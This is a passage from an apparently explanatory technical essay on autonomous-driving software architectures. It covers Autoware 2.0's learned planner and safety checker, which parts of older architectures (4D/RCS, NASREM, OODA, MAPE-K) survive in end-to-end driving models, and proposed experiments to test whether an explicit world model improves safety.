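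To address this weakness, the plan's final step adds a "safety guardian" that compares the learned model's path with the results of a separate perception system. The learned model could use cameras while the other system uses laser and radar, so that fog or glare is less likely to cause errors in both.

Most of this is still a plan. According to Autoware's *Architecture roadmap*, version 2.0.0 contains the framework and the first step, a learned planner that takes objects and a map from the existing system. The rule-based planner remains the default, and only one generator runs at a time. The selector's code exists, but the standard software doesn't start it. Instead, a simpler validator checks the learned planner's first candidate. Autoware 2.0 is therefore good evidence of how a major open-source project plans to combine learned and conventional driving, but not yet of how well the combination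 works.

### What is left of the four architectures

Of the parts of these architectures, the world model survives best, though its form has changed. *AutoE2E* builds a bird's-eye grid of 60,000 cells around the car, about as many as each Demo III map had. Each cell contains 256 learned numbers with no assigned meaning, whereas a cell in the 4D/RCS world model had a label such as road or water. The grid still combines information from several cameras and moments before the model chooses a path, so *AutoE2E* differs from the model-free robot Brooks envisioned. But the grid can't serve as a shared store like NASREM's global memory, because a separately trained module can't interpret the numbers.

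Learned driving systems can still have levels, in the form of models that run at different rates. The working group plans to add two slower models, which it has not yet built, to *AutoE2E*, which is meant to run ten times a second. One would reason about the scene and the other would predict how it will change, each once a second. This tenfold difference in rate matches the rule of thumb in 4D/RCS, and the *SWIFT* experiments showed that splitting the work between fast and slow models can work. The group doesn't intend to train all three models as one network, so it will have to define what information they exchange.

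Supervision fits a learned system more easily than the other parts of these architectures do, since a checker needs only the path and its own view of the road. A MAPE-K manager is also still useful. Autoware's documentation suggests using the conventional planner where a detailed map exists and an end-to-end model elsewhere, and a manager could switch between them. The manager would have fewer internal measurements, though, and might have to rely on camera diagnostics, the model's uncertainty and disagreements with other sensors.

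Learned driving systems still mostly fit OODA because it never specified interfaces between its stages. An end-to-end model can go from observation to action without a separate decision step, much like the implicit guidance path in Boyd's loop.

The strict command hierarchy of NASREM and 4D/RCS fits learned driving systems least well. Inside a single model, no level passes another a subgoal that an engineer could read or replace. Only the lowest part of the hierarchy remains, where a controller turns a path into steering and braking.

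### How to test the need for an explicit world model

In a fair test, engineers would train three planners using the same perception system and recordings. One would receive only explicit objects, forecasts and road areas, another only the learned features, and the third both. All three would then drive in the same closed-loop scenarios, including roads and hazards absent from the training data. If the planner with only explicit inputs crashed more often, and the gap persisted as the training data grew, the hand-made interface would be making driving less safe. If all three did equally well, engineers would have little reason to give up an interface they can inspect.

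Look proposes repeating the planner swap with the simulator's true object positions. If the textbook planner then completed most of the 131 runs in which both planners had crashed, a more accurate explicit world model would clearly help. If it still crashed, the problem would lie in forecasting or planning.

Engineers should also test whether the planner uses its explicit model, for example by deleting a cyclist from the object list while leaving the images and features unchanged. If the path stayed the same, the list would be a poor guide to the planner's decisions, however accurate it was. *AutoE2E* raises the same concern about models that explain their driving in words, because an explanation is useful only if it corresponds to the action.

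Such tests need many scenarios. Look's gains had standard errors of about 1.5 points with 436 scenarios, so a difference of less than 3 points could easily be chance. Halving the error would take about four times as many independent scenarios, but HUGSIM's scenarios are variations on a limited number of scenes.

Even if a learned planner passed all of these tests without an explicit world model, its checker would probably still need one. The checker can reject a path that turns too sharply for the tyres from the path alone, but it needs a pedestrian's position to reject a path that would hit them. Its model can be much smaller than the one 4D/RCS calls for. The speed rule that prevented most of the front collisions in AlpaSim relied on an estimate of only one object, the vehicle ahead.
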